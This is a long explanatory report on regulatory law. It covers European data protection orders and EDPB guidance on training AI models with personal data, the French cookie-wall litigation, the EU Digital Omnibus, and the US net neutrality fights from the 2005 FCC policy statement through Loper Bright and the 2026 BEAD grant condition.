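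In late January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, whether they trained on it and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

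The Garante had the same power as in 2023 but much less leverage, because DeepSeek did not negotiate, so nothing brought the block to an end. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it in March 2026 as a continuing ban, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it since. The provisional measure looks entrenched after nearly two years, though the objections behind it remain. The main defect is that Article 58(2)(f) sets no deadline for a final decision.

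X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok in May 2024 but did not let users opt out until July. In early August the Irish Data Protection Commission applied to the High Court under an Irish statute that lets it seek the urgent suspension of data processing. It did not need Article 66 because it was already the lead authority for X. Within days of the application, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September X made that undertaking permanent and the case ended.

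Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. Going to court took little time and gave X a hearing before any order took effect. But the case settled before the judge decided whether training on public posts without consent was lawful, and the undertaking did not cover later posts. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into how X trained Grok on Europeans' posts.

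Norway's case against Meta is the clearest example of Article 66 working as designed, although it concerned advertising rather than an AI service. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). In early July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice cast serious doubt on Meta's legal grounds for showing advertisements based on people's online behaviour. Ten days later the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, banned Meta from relying on those grounds to show such advertisements in Norway. The ban ran for three months from 4 August, and Datatilsynet threatened a penalty of one million kroner (about €90,000) a day. Facebook and Instagram stayed open, and Meta could still show such advertisements to people who consented.

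Meta asked the Oslo District Court to suspend the order and lost in September. Datatilsynet then went to the Board, which had refused a similar request from the Hamburg authority about WhatsApp in 2021. This time, on 27 October, the Board instructed the Irish authority to impose a permanent ban across the EEA within two weeks. Meta responded by offering users a choice between consenting to the advertisements and paying for a version without them. In 2025 the European Commission found that this choice breached the Digital Markets Act.

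### Acting first

The argument for acting first is that some harm to privacy is difficult to undo. A company can delete a database, but removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder, and OpenAI could not yet promise even to correct false statements. If an authority waits for a full investigation, the training may already be over. The Garante took twenty months to get from its emergency order to a fine, which a court then annulled on grounds unrelated to privacy. By contrast, the conditions it imposed in April 2023 took effect in less than three weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily, and the timing supports this.

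This argument fits the Grok case better than the ChatGPT one. X was still collecting and using posts, so stopping it prevented further training on them. OpenAI complied with the Italian order by blocking Italian users. This kept their new conversations out of its systems but did not remove Italians' data already in the models, which people elsewhere continued to use.

The most common complaint about the Italian order is that its reasoning was thin. Three days after it was issued, the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on an Italian discussion list, that the Garante had not explained why the matter was too urgent to convene its panel. The criticism is fair, because ChatGPT had already been public for four months without a proper privacy notice, and the panel was able to meet nine days after the order. The order also did not mention the leak, the one recent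 event that might have explained the hurry. American courts would probably reject an agency's claim of "good cause" on such a record. Norway's order was much easier to defend because the Court of Justice had just ruled on the legal question.

The other main objection is that the same law produced different results in neighbouring countries. Authorities in France, Spain, Poland and Germany investigated ChatGPT in 2023, but none blocked it. The taskforce that the Board set up to coordinate them published only preliminary views, in May 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum counts the annulled Italian decision as the only final one in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately, according to *Establish, Then Escape*. A company in Milan could therefore lose a tool that its competitor in Lyon kept, although both companies' customers had the same rights under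 the GDPR.

Article 66 addresses much of this by requiring an authority to persuade the Board within three months or let its measure lapse. Authorities that act under Article 58(2)(f) against a company with no European base face no such limit. A similar limit on the Garante's orders would not have affected ChatGPT, which was back in four weeks, but it would have required a decision on DeepSeek by the spring of 2025.

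Authorities also have gentler options than emergency orders. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta, without an order, to pause its plans to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted almost a year. In 2025 the Garante issued a formal warning about deepfakes to people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff to imitate others (Garante (2026)). Persuasion worked on Meta partly because it knew the authority could go further. It would not have worked on DeepSeek, which denied that the law applied to it.

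The orders have had little visible effect on later legislation. The closest match is Italy's AI law of September 2025, which requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI. In 2023 the Garante had demanded parental consent for everyone under 18, whereas the law lets older teenagers decide for themselves. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the legislators were following the Garante.

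## European data protection guidance on consent and AI training

Besides issuing orders, European data protection authorities publish guidance on how they interpret the GDPR. In 2020 France's highest administrative court struck down part of one such document because the French authority had used it to impose a ban. By contrast, a German court relied on the European Data Protection Board's December 2024 guidance on AI models within six months of its adoption, and the European Commission then proposed adding similar rules to the GDPR.

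### The French ban on cookie walls

A "cookie wall" shuts out website visitors who refuse cookies, the small files that can track what people do online. French law requires consent for tracking cookies, and consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely. In guidelines of 4 July 2019, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, took the view that consent obtained through a cookie wall is never freely given, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

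Privacy campaigners sued because they thought the CNIL was too lenient. It had announced that it would hold off on penalties while websites adapted. The Conseil d'État refused to annul that announcement, as Lallet (2020) noted in *Association des agences conseil en communication et autres* when advising the court on the later case. Trade associations for advertisers and online media sued because they thought the CNIL was too strict, and asked the Conseil d'État to annul the guidelines or, failing that, to refer thirteen questions to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

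The associations could sue directly because French courts are more open to challenges to regulators' non-binding statements than the CJEU was in the French banks' case. Since 2016 the Conseil d'État has reviewed such statements if they are likely to have significant effects or are meant to change behaviour.

On 19 June 2020 the court annulled the ban on cookie walls. The Conseil d'État (2020) held that the CNIL could not lawfully use guidelines to impose a general ban deduced only from the requirement that consent be free. The court did not decide whether cookie walls are lawful (Orrick, *French Court Annuls Parts of the CNIL’s Cookie Guidelines*, 2020), so the CNIL could still find a particular website's wall unlawful if it examined the facts.

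The court upheld most of the guidelines. According to Osborne Clarke, it accepted that websites must make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, ask for consent to each purpose, name the companies that place cookies and be able to prove that people consented. It also rejected a complaint that the CNIL had treated the Board's views as binding. Timelex explains that the court saw the references to the Board's work as a normal way of keeping the GDPR uniform across Europe.

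The CNIL promised the same day to comply, Hunton reported. In September 2020 it issued revised guidelines that dropped its general ban on cookie walls. It wrote that they may undermine free consent in some cases and that it would judge them individually. In 2022 it published criteria for these judgments, including whether people who refuse cookies have a fair alternative, such as a reasonably priced subscription. It also began to enforce the parts of its guidance that the court had upheld. In January 2022 it announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them.

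### When a trained model is anonymous

The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, its guidance on AI models, on 17 December 2024. The Irish authority, the lead regulator for most of the large AI companies, had requested the opinion under Article 64 of the GDPR, which allows at most fourteen weeks. According to slides by the Board's secretariat, the deadline made it hard to consult the public, and the Board could not do so afterwards because the opinion was final (EDPB (2025)).

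The Irish authority's first question was whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. If it does not, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it. EDPB (2024) declined to treat all such models as anonymous and told national authorities to judge each claim on its facts. A model qualifies only if two things are very unlikely:

- Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model.
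- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Slaughter and May adds that the authority should follow older European guidance on anonymisation and ask whether anyone could single a person out, link records about them or infer facts about them. The developer has to prove its claim of anonymity with evidence such as records of how it chose and cleaned its data and the results of tests against known extraction attacks.

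This test is demanding for a large language model because a single disclosure may be enough to fail it. A model might reveal nothing about almost everyone in its training data and still reproduce details about a politician whose name appears thousands of times. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) warns that such a case could mean the whole model no longer counts as anonymous. The firm also argues that under EU case law only lawful means of identification count. If so, many models would pass more easily, but that reading fits poorly with the Board's interest in resistance to attacks, since most attackers do not have permission.

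### Legitimate interest, worked through one example

If the model is not anonymous, or if the question is about the training itself, the developer needs a legal basis. Asking everyone for consent is rarely practical, so most developers rely on legitimate interest. The Board confirmed that they may, but only if they pass a three-step test that the CJEU developed in earlier cases.

Suppose a company runs an online forum for cyclists. It wants to use twenty million public posts that members have written since 2010 to train an assistant that answers repair questions.

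Under the first step, the company's interest must be lawful, real and precisely stated. "Developing AI" would probably be too vague, but a repair assistant for members is specific. The Board gave a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that could qualify.

Next, the company must show that it needs the personal data. An assistant can learn how to adjust a gear without data on who wrote each post, so the company should remove names and contact details before training. It should also check whether five million posts would work nearly as well as twenty million, and leave out the sections where members chat about their lives. If a less intrusive method would be equally effective, the company fails this step, no matter how valuable the assistant is.

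The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the members'. A member who described a marital row in 2012 might suffer if the assistant repeated the story. The Board put a lot of weight on what people can reasonably expect. The fact that a post is public does not settle this, because somebody who gave advice about brakes in 2012 could hardly have foreseen a language model. The company can improve its position by taking measures beyond those the GDPR already requires, such as announcing the plan months ahead, letting any member opt out without giving a reason, and filtering personal details out of the assistant's answers.

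With those measures, the forum would have a fair chance of passing. A company that copied the same posts without any connection to the forum's members would be less likely to pass, because it could not easily warn them and they would have less reason to expect the copying. The Board suggested that such companies skip sites that object to automated copying and keep a list of people who have opted out.

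Even the forum would still need a separate justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects sensitive data, because some posts describe injuries and so contain health data. The Board left Article 9 out of the opinion. This is a serious omission for any company that trains on what people write freely, since it cannot know in advance which posts contain sensitive facts.

### If the training was unlawful

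Now suppose the company trained the assistant without telling anyone, and an authority finds that it had no legal basis. The authority can fine it, restrict the model's use or order it to delete some of the data. In a serious case it can order the company to delete the whole model. If the model survives, the Board distinguished three situations for its later use:

- The forum runs the assistant itself, and the model still contains personal data. The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the use unlawful too. If the company relies on legitimate interest again, the earlier breach counts against it.
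- A chain of bicycle shops licenses the model. The chain is responsible for its own use and should have checked, in proportion to the risk, how the developer got the data. A published ruling against the developer would be hard to overlook.
- The company makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, so the earlier breach does not affect it. Personal data that customers type into the assistant still needs its own legal basis.

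The last rule gives developers a reason to remove personal data, but it also lets a company that trained a model unlawfully keep most of the benefit, minus any fine. How often this will matter depends on how many developers can prove that a large model is anonymous, which few are likely to find easy.

### How courts have used the opinion

The first major test came from Meta, which had paused its AI training plans in 2024 at the Irish authority's request. In spring 2025 it announced that from 27 May it would train on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

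The judges accepted Meta's commercial aim as a legitimate interest and, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, cited the Board's opinion that AI training can rest on this basis. On necessity, they found that training needs large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymise in full, and that no milder method would work as well. In the balancing test, they counted in Meta's favour that it had informed users in 2024 and let them object, according to heise's *Urgent decision*. Mondaq reports that the court also stressed Meta's compliance with the Board's opinion.

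The court also addressed sensitive data, which the Board had left out. It decided that for facts about people other than the author, such as a friend's illness, the ban in Article 9 applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. It took this idea from a CJEU ruling on search engines. The reading is generous, because most people will never learn that a friend's post about them is in a training set.

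Freshfields (2025) called the ruling convincing and in line with the views of the Irish authority and the Board. That is fair for the three steps, but the Board's opinion did not require this result. The Hamburg data protection authority, which is represented on the Board through Germany's delegation, told the court that it had serious doubts about Meta's plan to train on the largest set of public posts in Europe. It was less concerned about posts from after mid-2024, when users knew about the training. It had announced that it would use the GDPR's urgency procedure against Meta in Germany, but gave this up after the ruling.

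The Cologne ruling on the injunction is final, but the judges examined the evidence only summarily, and the association can still bring a full case. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's similar application for lack of urgency, without having to settle the legal question. Courts do not yet appear to have applied the Board's test for anonymous models or its rules on unlawful training.

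The Rome court that annulled OpenAI's fine treated a 2019 opinion of the Board almost as legislation. The Cologne judges reached their conclusion from the GDPR itself and used the Board's 2024 opinion more as support, which is closer to how a non-binding text should work.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that delays deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026. The part on data protection would add Article 88c to the GDPR, which would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

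Much of the Commission's proposal resembles the Board's opinion. The Commission kept the balancing of interests and required safeguards, including careful selection of data and protection against disclosure of data retained in models. The two are closest on objections, though the Commission was stricter. The Board had mentioned an unconditional opt-out as one measure a developer might offer, while the Commission proposed an unconditional right to object for everyone.

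The member states, which negotiate in the Council, first opposed the article and then restored it. On 10 February 2026 the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor advised that it was unnecessary, as *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* records. In April the member states opposed it, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. By June they had moved what remained of the idea into the law's explanatory recitals and future guidance from the Board, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 21 October they agreed a negotiating position that brought the article back as 88bis.

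| | Board's opinion, December 2024 | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible after a three-step test | Explicit in the GDPR | Explicit in the GDPR |
| Balancing against people's rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the existing Article 6 |
| Right to object | Unconditional opt-out as an optional extra | Unconditional | The ordinary right in Article 21 |
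| Sensitive data in training sets | Not covered | Exemption for leftover traces | Exemption for leftover traces |
| What counts as personal data | A strict test for anonymous models | A narrower definition | Same definition, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |

The last two rows show the biggest departures from the guidance. Under the Council's text, a training set may contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that finds some must delete it (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would solve the cycling forum's problem with posts about injuries, provided the forum had not sought them out.

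The Council rejected the narrower definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* traces the rejection to opposition that began in February. But the Council added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes or aliases replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. A developer could then buy a pseudonymised data set and train on it largely outside the GDPR, while the seller would still be bound by the regulation. The Board's demanding test for anonymous models would matter less to that developer, though it could matter again if the model's answers allowed users to identify someone. Neither proposal appears to take up the Board's answers on unlawful training.

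Critics and supporters disagree about how much the AI article changes. The privacy group noyb, which has brought many of the main GDPR complaints against large technology companies, calls the article "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that processing in the context of AI would automatically become lawful, even for data that people entered decades ago. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises an article by two German lawyers who think the Commission's version mostly confirms existing law. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* largely agrees, and adds that a right to object is of little use once a model has absorbed the data.

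noyb overstates the legal change, because a company would still have to weigh its interests against people's rights. It has a stronger point about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the right to object and the duty to take suitable measures, which already apply to all processing. Under the Board's test, a developer cannot count such measures in its favour, so a law that presents them as the safeguards for AI may encourage authorities and courts to accept less. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, made a related objection to the Commission's draft, that a special article ties large-scale model development to legitimate interest in advance.

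The package would also turn some guidance on cookies into law. Under the Council's version, websites would have to let people refuse with one click and could not ask again for four months. The Commission had proposed six months, the period the CNIL recommended in 2020 for remembering a visitor's choice. Other European authorities had also insisted on an easy way to refuse, so the CNIL's guidelines are at most one of several sources.

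Parliament has yet to agree its position, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, and Parliament's position was due in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). That date now looks doubtful. Members had tabled more than a thousand amendments on data protection and cookies (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), and on 7 December the Swedish business federation reported that talks in Parliament had paused over a split in the EPP, the largest group (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Digital Omnibus*). For now, companies that train AI on personal data have only the existing GDPR and the Board's opinion to guide them.

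### Who can challenge the Board

The Board also makes binding decisions, mainly to settle disputes between national authorities. In July 2021 it settled a dispute over how WhatsApp informed people of what it did with their data, and told the Irish authority to raise its planned fine. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million. WhatsApp sued the Board, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in December 2022. The court reasoned that the Board's decision was only a step towards the Irish one, which WhatsApp could challenge in Ireland.

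The CJEU overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*. It held that the Board's decision expressed its final position and bound the Irish authority, which had no discretion on the points the Board had settled. The decision therefore directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether the Board had been right.

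EU courts do not annul texts that bind nobody. This also rules out challenges to opinions such as Opinion 28/2024, which does not oblige an authority to reach any particular result about any company. The General Court applied this rule in April 2025, when it found inadmissible Meta's request to annul a 2024 opinion on large platforms that make users choose between paying and accepting tracking.

A company that disagrees with the opinion on AI models can challenge it indirectly in two ways. It can ask a national judge to refer the question to the CJEU, as the French banks did with the banking guidelines. It can also wait for the Board to issue a binding decision on the point. If a national authority departs from the opinion, another authority or the Commission can ask the Board for such a decision, and a company directly affected by the decision could now challenge it.

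Both routes are slower than the one the French advertisers took, which removed the CNIL's ban in less than a year. The advertisers had no equivalent route against the Board, which also objected to cookie walls in its May 2020 guidelines on consent. Lawyers disagree about how far that objection goes. K&L Gates (2020) thinks the Board left room for case-by-case assessment, while Timelex reads the guidelines as finding the practice incompatible with EU law. The Board's wording, that access to a service must not depend on accepting cookies, is closer to Timelex's reading and very close to the sentence that the Conseil d'État struck out.

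## The US policy statement on net neutrality and twenty years of litigation

French judges struck down the ban on cookie walls because the data protection authority had imposed it through guidelines, although nobody doubted the authority's power to regulate cookies. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services, had a more basic problem when it tried to enforce its net neutrality policy statement in 2008, because Congress had never clearly given it power over internet providers. The FCC tried three legal grounds for regulating them and lost on the last one in January 2025.

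The dispute was about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A neutral provider does not block or slow lawful websites and apps, or sell their owners faster delivery. Supporters worry that a company like Comcast, which sells both internet access and television, could otherwise slow a rival's video service. Providers answer that they need to manage congestion, and many also fear that neutrality rules could lead to price regulation.

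### Four principles that were not rules

Under US communications law, a company that offers a "telecommunications service", such as an ordinary telephone line, is a common carrier. It must serve everyone on fair terms, and the FCC can regulate its prices. The FCC has much less power over an "information service". In 2002 it classified cable internet as an information service, and in June 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X*.

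On 5 August 2005 the FCC gave internet access over telephone lines the same light treatment. It adopted a short policy statement as a companion to this deregulation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Other Shoe Drops After Brand X* (2005) describes. The FCC's *Policy Statement* (2005) lists four things to which consumers are entitled:

- access to the lawful internet content of their choice
- applications and services of their choice, subject to the needs of law enforcement
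- connection of any legal device that does not harm the network
- competition among network, application, service and content providers

In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that they were "not adopting rules" and that the principles were subject to "reasonable network management", which they did not define. They promised only to take the principles into account in later policymaking. Kevin Martin, the FCC's chairman, was confident that regulation "is not, nor will be, required", according to Converge Digest's *FCC Adopts Policy Statement on Broadband Internet Access* (2005).

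The FCC nevertheless bound some large providers to the principles for limited periods by making compliance a condition of mergers it approved in the following two years. The Federal Reserve has similar leverage over banks that need its permission to expand.

### The order against Comcast

In 2007 Comcast subscribers discovered that the company was interfering with peer-to-peer programs, which let people share large files directly with one another. Two advocacy groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, complained to the FCC that this violated the 2005 statement. Comcast replied that it was managing scarce capacity.

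The FCC took public comments and ruled against Comcast in 2008. It found that the company could have managed its traffic without singling out one kind of program. Comcast had already agreed to change its methods, so the FCC only ordered it to disclose the details. An injunction would follow automatically if Comcast did not do as it had promised. Comcast complied but challenged the order in court.

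The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw the order out in April 2010 in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. The judges explained that the FCC had no express power over Comcast's internet service and was relying on its "ancillary" authority, which lets it do what is necessary to carry out its other duties. The Supreme Court had accepted such an argument in 1968 for FCC restrictions on early cable television meant to protect local broadcasters, because Congress had expressly put the FCC in charge of broadcasting.

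In the Comcast case, the FCC relied mainly on passages describing Congress's aims, such as promoting the development of the internet. The court held that these passages delegate no power. The FCC's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the same theory might one day support extensive regulation of Comcast's prices, and the judges saw almost no limit to it. The FCC also cited more specific provisions, and Morgan Lewis' *D.C. Circuit Overturns FCC's Net Neutrality Enforcement Against Comcast* (2010) lists why each failed. One was section 706, a 1996 provision on encouraging broadband, which the FCC had earlier read as granting no regulatory power.

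Comcast had also objected that the FCC should have made a rule before punishing anyone. The court did not rule on that objection, although Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes it as the reason the court vacated the order. A binding rule with the same legal basis would have failed too, so the case is little help in deciding whether an agency may enforce a policy statement.

### From the 2010 rules to the 2017 repeal

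The later rounds turned on whether the FCC could find a better legal ground.

| FCC action | Legal ground | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 order against Comcast | Ancillary authority | Struck down, 2010 |
| 2010 rules | Section 706 | Mostly struck down, 2014 |
| 2015 rules | Broadband is a telecommunications service | Upheld, 2016 |
| 2017 repeal | Broadband is an information service | Mostly upheld, 2019 |
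| 2024 rules | Broadband is a telecommunications service | Struck down, 2025 |

The FCC proposed codifying the four principles in 2009 and adopted binding rules in December 2010. It argued that providers had continued to block or degrade content despite the 2005 principles (FCC (2011)). It also wrote that the new rules "follow directly" from the 2005 statement, in a text reproduced in the FCC's *Disclosure Requirements for the Open Internet*. The wording supports this, since the ban on blocking covered lawful content, applications, services and harmless devices, subject to reasonable network management, which is close to the first three principles. The entitlement to competition did not become a rule. The FCC also required providers to disclose how they managed traffic, and barred fixed-line providers from unreasonable discrimination.

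The FCC based the rules on section 706, which it now read as a grant of power. Verizon sued. In January 2014 the D.C. Circuit accepted the new reading but struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination, leaving only the disclosure rule in force. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to treat information service providers as common carriers, and the court found that requiring them to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms did so.

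In 2015 the FCC moved broadband into the telecommunications category. It banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and paid prioritisation, but chose not to set prices. The D.C. Circuit upheld these rules in 2016 by two votes to one. In December 2017, under a Republican majority, the FCC reversed the classification and repealed the bans. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of that decision in 2019.

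Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges had to accept any reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute by the agency in charge of it, even if they would have chosen another. The same court could therefore approve opposite readings of the same words, and providers' legal duties depended on which party controlled the FCC.

### How Loper Bright decided the last round

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they no longer have to defer to it when the text is unclear. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch used net neutrality as an example of the reversals that deference had allowed.

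The FCC, under a Democratic majority, had restored the 2015 approach two months before *Loper Bright*. Providers challenged the new rules in several courts, and the cases went to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Ohio. The court suspended the rules in August 2024 and struck them down on 2 January 2025.

The case depended on what a broadband company offers its customers. The Act defines an information service as the offering of a capability to store, retrieve or otherwise handle information via telecommunications. A telecommunications service transmits whatever the user chooses to send, without changing it. In the FCC's view, customers buy transmission, and the provider's other functions only support it. Those functions, which the Sixth Circuit (2024) described when it suspended the rules, include looking up the numerical address behind a website's name and keeping copies of popular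 content close to users.

The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), holding that providers offer only an information service because they give customers the capability to retrieve information. It reached the same result for mobile broadband, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. Under *Chevron*, the FCC would have needed only a reasonable reading, and the D.C. Circuit had already found the FCC's reading reasonable in 2016. The Sixth Circuit wrote that *Loper Bright* allowed it to "end the FCC's vacillations", CFO Dive reported.

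Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. The agency's powers over telephone calls, which it has used against AI-generated voices, come from other provisions. Another appeals court could still read the Act differently, and Davis Polk expects such conflicts to become more common now that each court interprets statutes for itself. But the advocacy groups that defended the 2024 rules decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

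### Where the principles survived

The classification of broadband as an information service, which defeated the FCC's net neutrality rules in court, also helped the states. When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it tried to bar states from making their own. The D.C. Circuit struck down that part of the repeal in 2019, reasoning that an agency without power to regulate broadband in this way could not stop states from doing so.

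Seven states and Puerto Rico adopted their own policies after the repeal, according to AP's *California's net neutrality law springs to life*. California's 2018 statute went furthest. It bans blocking, throttling and paid prioritisation, and its ban on blocking copies the FCC's earlier wording almost exactly. It is the clearest codification of the 2005 principles, which reached it through the later FCC rules. It also restricts "zero-rating", the practice of exempting chosen apps from customers' data limits. According to the law professor Barbara van Schewick, a prominent supporter of net neutrality, it is the only state law that matches all the lost federal protections (Ars Technica's *ISPs fear wave of state laws after New York's $15 broadband mandate*).

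The bill had gained support that summer after Verizon slowed the mobile connection that Santa Clara County firefighters were using to coordinate crews during a record wildfire. Verizon refused to restore full speed unless the firefighters bought a more expensive plan.

The US Justice Department sued California as soon as the governor signed the law, and internet providers sued too. The state did not enforce the law until March 2021, after a new administration had dropped the federal suit and a judge had refused the providers an injunction. A federal appeals court sided with California in January 2022, and the providers dropped their case that year.

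The principles also survived in providers' own commitments. By 2010 many providers had endorsed them, and after the 2017 repeal the largest companies publicly promised not to block or throttle lawful content. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks such a promise, but the company decides what to promise and can withdraw it. *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026) recounts that AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from data limits when California's law became enforceable. Their voluntary commitments had not covered that practice. Customers who had enjoyed the free data lost it. AT&T ended its exemptions nationwide and blamed California, but van Schewick told Ars Technica that a provider can follow the law in California alone.

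### The 2026 grant condition

The main threat to California's law in 2026 is a term in a grant agreement. In 2021 Congress created a broadband fund of about $42 billion, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, distributes. NTIA at first attached its own net neutrality requirements to the money. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that a 2025 policy notice removed them. In November 2025 the agency went further and added a clause known as Condition 50.

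A state that accepts BEAD money must agree not to enforce net neutrality rules, or any regulation of broadband rates and terms, against a funded provider or its affiliates. The promise covers the provider's service throughout the state, including places the grant does not reach. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), the state must also copy the clause word for word into its contract with each provider, which gives every provider its own contractual right against enforcement. NTIA argues that state rules threaten the finances of the funded projects. According to Community Networks, NTIA did not have to seek public comment on the condition because the APA's ordinary procedure does not apply to it.

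California's share is $1.42 billion, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Van Schewick calculates that the promise would last fourteen years and would protect three of the state's four major home internet providers and two of the three major wireless carriers. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimates that the condition could cost Californians $5 billion to $16 billion in existing benefits. Much of this would come from the loss of low-cost plans, not from net neutrality.

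New York signed despite its own law requiring cheap plans. California accepted the money on 2 November 2026 but sent a letter reserving its legal objections, Johnson reported in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (2026). Its utilities commission wrote that it cannot waive its legal duties or bind other state authorities, and that it will sign contracts with providers once the two sides resolve their disagreements. The NTIA replied that the award terms are the whole agreement, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Van Schewick thinks the letter preserves California's arguments without changing the terms. The dispute appears unresolved as of early December. California's statute remains in force, but the state may have promised not to use it against the companies that matter most.

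### Whether the statement delayed a federal law

Congress has never passed a net neutrality law, perhaps partly because the 2005 statement made legislation seem less urgent. Martin presented the principles as a reason regulation would be unnecessary, and the 2008 order made it seem that the FCC could already deal with violations. Until the court ruled in 2010, members of Congress who opposed a stricter law could argue that the existing arrangements worked.

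Events in 2006 give this reading some support. That June the House rejected an amendment that would have imposed stricter duties on providers. It then passed a telecommunications bill that would have let the FCC enforce the 2005 statement case by case but not make further rules on the subject. The statement had become the mild alternative to a strong law, but it had also come close to becoming law itself. The bill died in the Senate, where a committee had split 11 to 11 on stricter duties. If it had become law, the FCC would have had express authority when it ruled against Comcast.

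What happened after 2010 fits better with the view that Congress would not have acted anyway. When the court ruled for Comcast, Mondaq (2010) judged it more likely that Congress would have to give the FCC explicit authority. Congress voted several times over the following decade, and each time only one chamber acted:

- In 2011 the House voted to cancel the 2010 rules under the Congressional Review Act, and the Senate refused.
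- In 2018 the Senate voted to cancel the 2017 repeal, and the House never held a vote.
- In 2019 the House passed a bill to restore the 2015 rules, and the Senate did not take it up.

No federal ban on blocking was in force from mid-2018, and Congress still could not agree, so the deadlock in those years cannot be explained by a federal stopgap reducing the pressure to legislate. The parties disagreed about the substance, above all whether to treat broadband companies as common carriers.

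The statement probably mattered most in 2005 and 2006, when commissioners of both parties had just endorsed the same principles and a modest law was within reach. Later, *Chevron* may have been a bigger obstacle to legislation than the statement, because each party could expect to regain control of the FCC and get its preferred policy without compromising in Congress. If that was the main obstacle, *Loper Bright* should have made a federal law more likely by removing the alternative. Congress does not appear to have passed one in the 23 months since the Sixth Circuit's ruling, although that is a short time in a dispute of more than twenty years.

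## FCC rulings on AI voices and phone-network security

In the net neutrality cases, the FCC lost when judges decided that it had claimed powers an old statute did not give it. Around the time of the last of these cases, the FCC applied old statutes to new dangers in two rulings. In February 2024 it ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices. In January 2025 it ruled that a 1994 law on wiretaps requires phone companies to secure their networks against hackers. Both rulings took effect immediately, but a new FCC majority withdrew the second after ten months.

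### What a declaratory ruling is

An agency uses a declaratory ruling to settle doubt about what existing law means. In theory, the ruling adds no duties beyond those Congress created in the statute, so the FCC can skip notice and comment without showing "good cause".

A declaratory ruling carries more weight than ordinary guidance because the FCC presents its reading as mandatory and companies can challenge it directly in a federal appeals court. When an agency writes a binding rule, it can use power delegated by Congress to choose details such as deadlines and exemptions, but in a declaratory ruling it has to argue that the statute already contains whatever it announces. The ruling therefore loses its legal basis if a court or a later commission reads the statute differently.

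### The fake Biden calls

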